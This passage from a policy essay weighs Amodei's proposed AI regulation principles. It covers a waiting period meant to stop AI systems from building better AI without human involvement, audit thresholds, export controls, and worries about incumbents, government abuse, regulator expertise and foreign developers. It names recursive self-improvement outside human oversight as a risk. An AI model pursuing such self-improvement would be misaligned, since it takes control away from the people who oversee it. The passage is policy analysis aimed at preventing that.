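The first three principles extend his earlier proposals. The fourth is a new kind of rule, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of its current one. Its staff continue at this pace during the waiting period, and afterwards the newest model speeds up the remaining work. The table shows how long the whole job takes.

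| Effect of the newest model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work goes 3 times as fast | 60 days | 69 days | 120 days |
| Work goes 10 times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 99 days |

The 90-day rule doubles the time in the first case and multiplies it by more than five in the second. A waiting period therefore has the greatest effect when AI research is accelerating most. It also doesn't require deciding in advance how much computing power is dangerous. But the delay is useful only if people learn something from it, and a flaw that takes six months to find would still go unnoticed during a three-month wait.

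According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The postponement is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses after its accidents, because Amodei says no incident caused it. But Anthropic calls these measures experiments, and on the figures in the table, a 14-day wait adds only nine days when the new model triples the speed of research.

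The fifth principle depends on measuring capability and safety on comparable scales. Amodei suggests that a qualified agency such as CAISI could set the thresholds, but he gives no values. Without values, a developer cannot tell whether its next model would be legal, and a regulator under pressure could set the thresholds anywhere.

Access is also harder to limit for AI than for uranium, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if they target the right bottlenecks. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Inspectors could count them, though the same chip can train a dangerous model or run a harmless chatbot.

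### Whether the rules would protect large companies

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's proposals would help the leading developers keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that these developers can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules. The thresholds partly address this concern, since most start-ups never train a model near the frontier. But a challenger that catches up would take on the new duties just as it starts to threaten the leaders. A $20 million audit would cost 4% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and less than 0.1% for Anthropic.

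The objection applies much less to a waiting period. In Anthropic's trial, the wait covers only models that push the frontier forward. A law with the same scope would slow the leader while its challengers caught up. Anthropic might withstand the delay better than a start-up could, but the rule would be an odd choice for a leading company whose main aim was to shut out competitors. For audits, legislators could reduce the burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue. New York does this only in part, by dividing its office's costs among large developers.

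### Whether governments would abuse their power

A government that can block AI models can use that power to favour its allies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model, or holding back a company while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. The James Madison Institute fears that officials could block models to extract political concessions. These fears are reasonable, because the administration that shut down Fable 5 was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of AI. But it also restricted OpenAI, so a grudge against one company does not fully explain its behaviour.

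Amodei's June proposal would confine the power to the four areas of risk and include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress adds that companies should be able to go to court and that Congress should be able to overrule the president. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) calls for free-speech protections in any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

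The James Madison Institute wants testing to stay voluntary, which gives officials less power to abuse. CAISI has run voluntary tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. But voluntary testing cannot stop a developer that refuses to take part, and the summer of 2026 showed that a president may find other ways to pressure developers. A public law with narrow powers and quick appeals would probably leave less room for favouritism than having no law did.

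### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called its approvals "almost vibes-based". CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, according to the Atlantic Council.

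Governments could hire more experts and charge developers for them. They could also let approved private evaluators do the testing, as Amodei suggests, but relying too much on the companies themselves can be dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator.

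Some rules require more government expertise than others. Strict liability leaves the developer to estimate the danger, and a fixed waiting period requires officials to know only that a model is much more capable than the last one. Approval requires them to judge whether the model is safe. A government with little expertise should therefore start with reporting, liability and evaluators it can learn from, and be slower to rely on its own judgment that a model is harmless.

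### Whether foreign developers would escape

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing models could hand Chinese developers a victory. Laws can cover foreign companies that serve local customers. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the EU's rules cover any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. New York's act applies to any model developed, deployed or operated in the state. But neither law can easily control a model that a foreign developer uses only in its own country, or one whose weights people have already downloaded.

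This matters most for limits on pace. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example where a new model triples the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets a developer back 60 days per model, so three models would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Amodei would therefore combine the wait with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. He also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China. As a first step, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

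Foreign competition is a weaker reason to reject the other remedies. An American developer that had to pay for accidents or give evaluators access might lose some money and a few weeks, but its customers and neighbours would be safer whatever happened in China.
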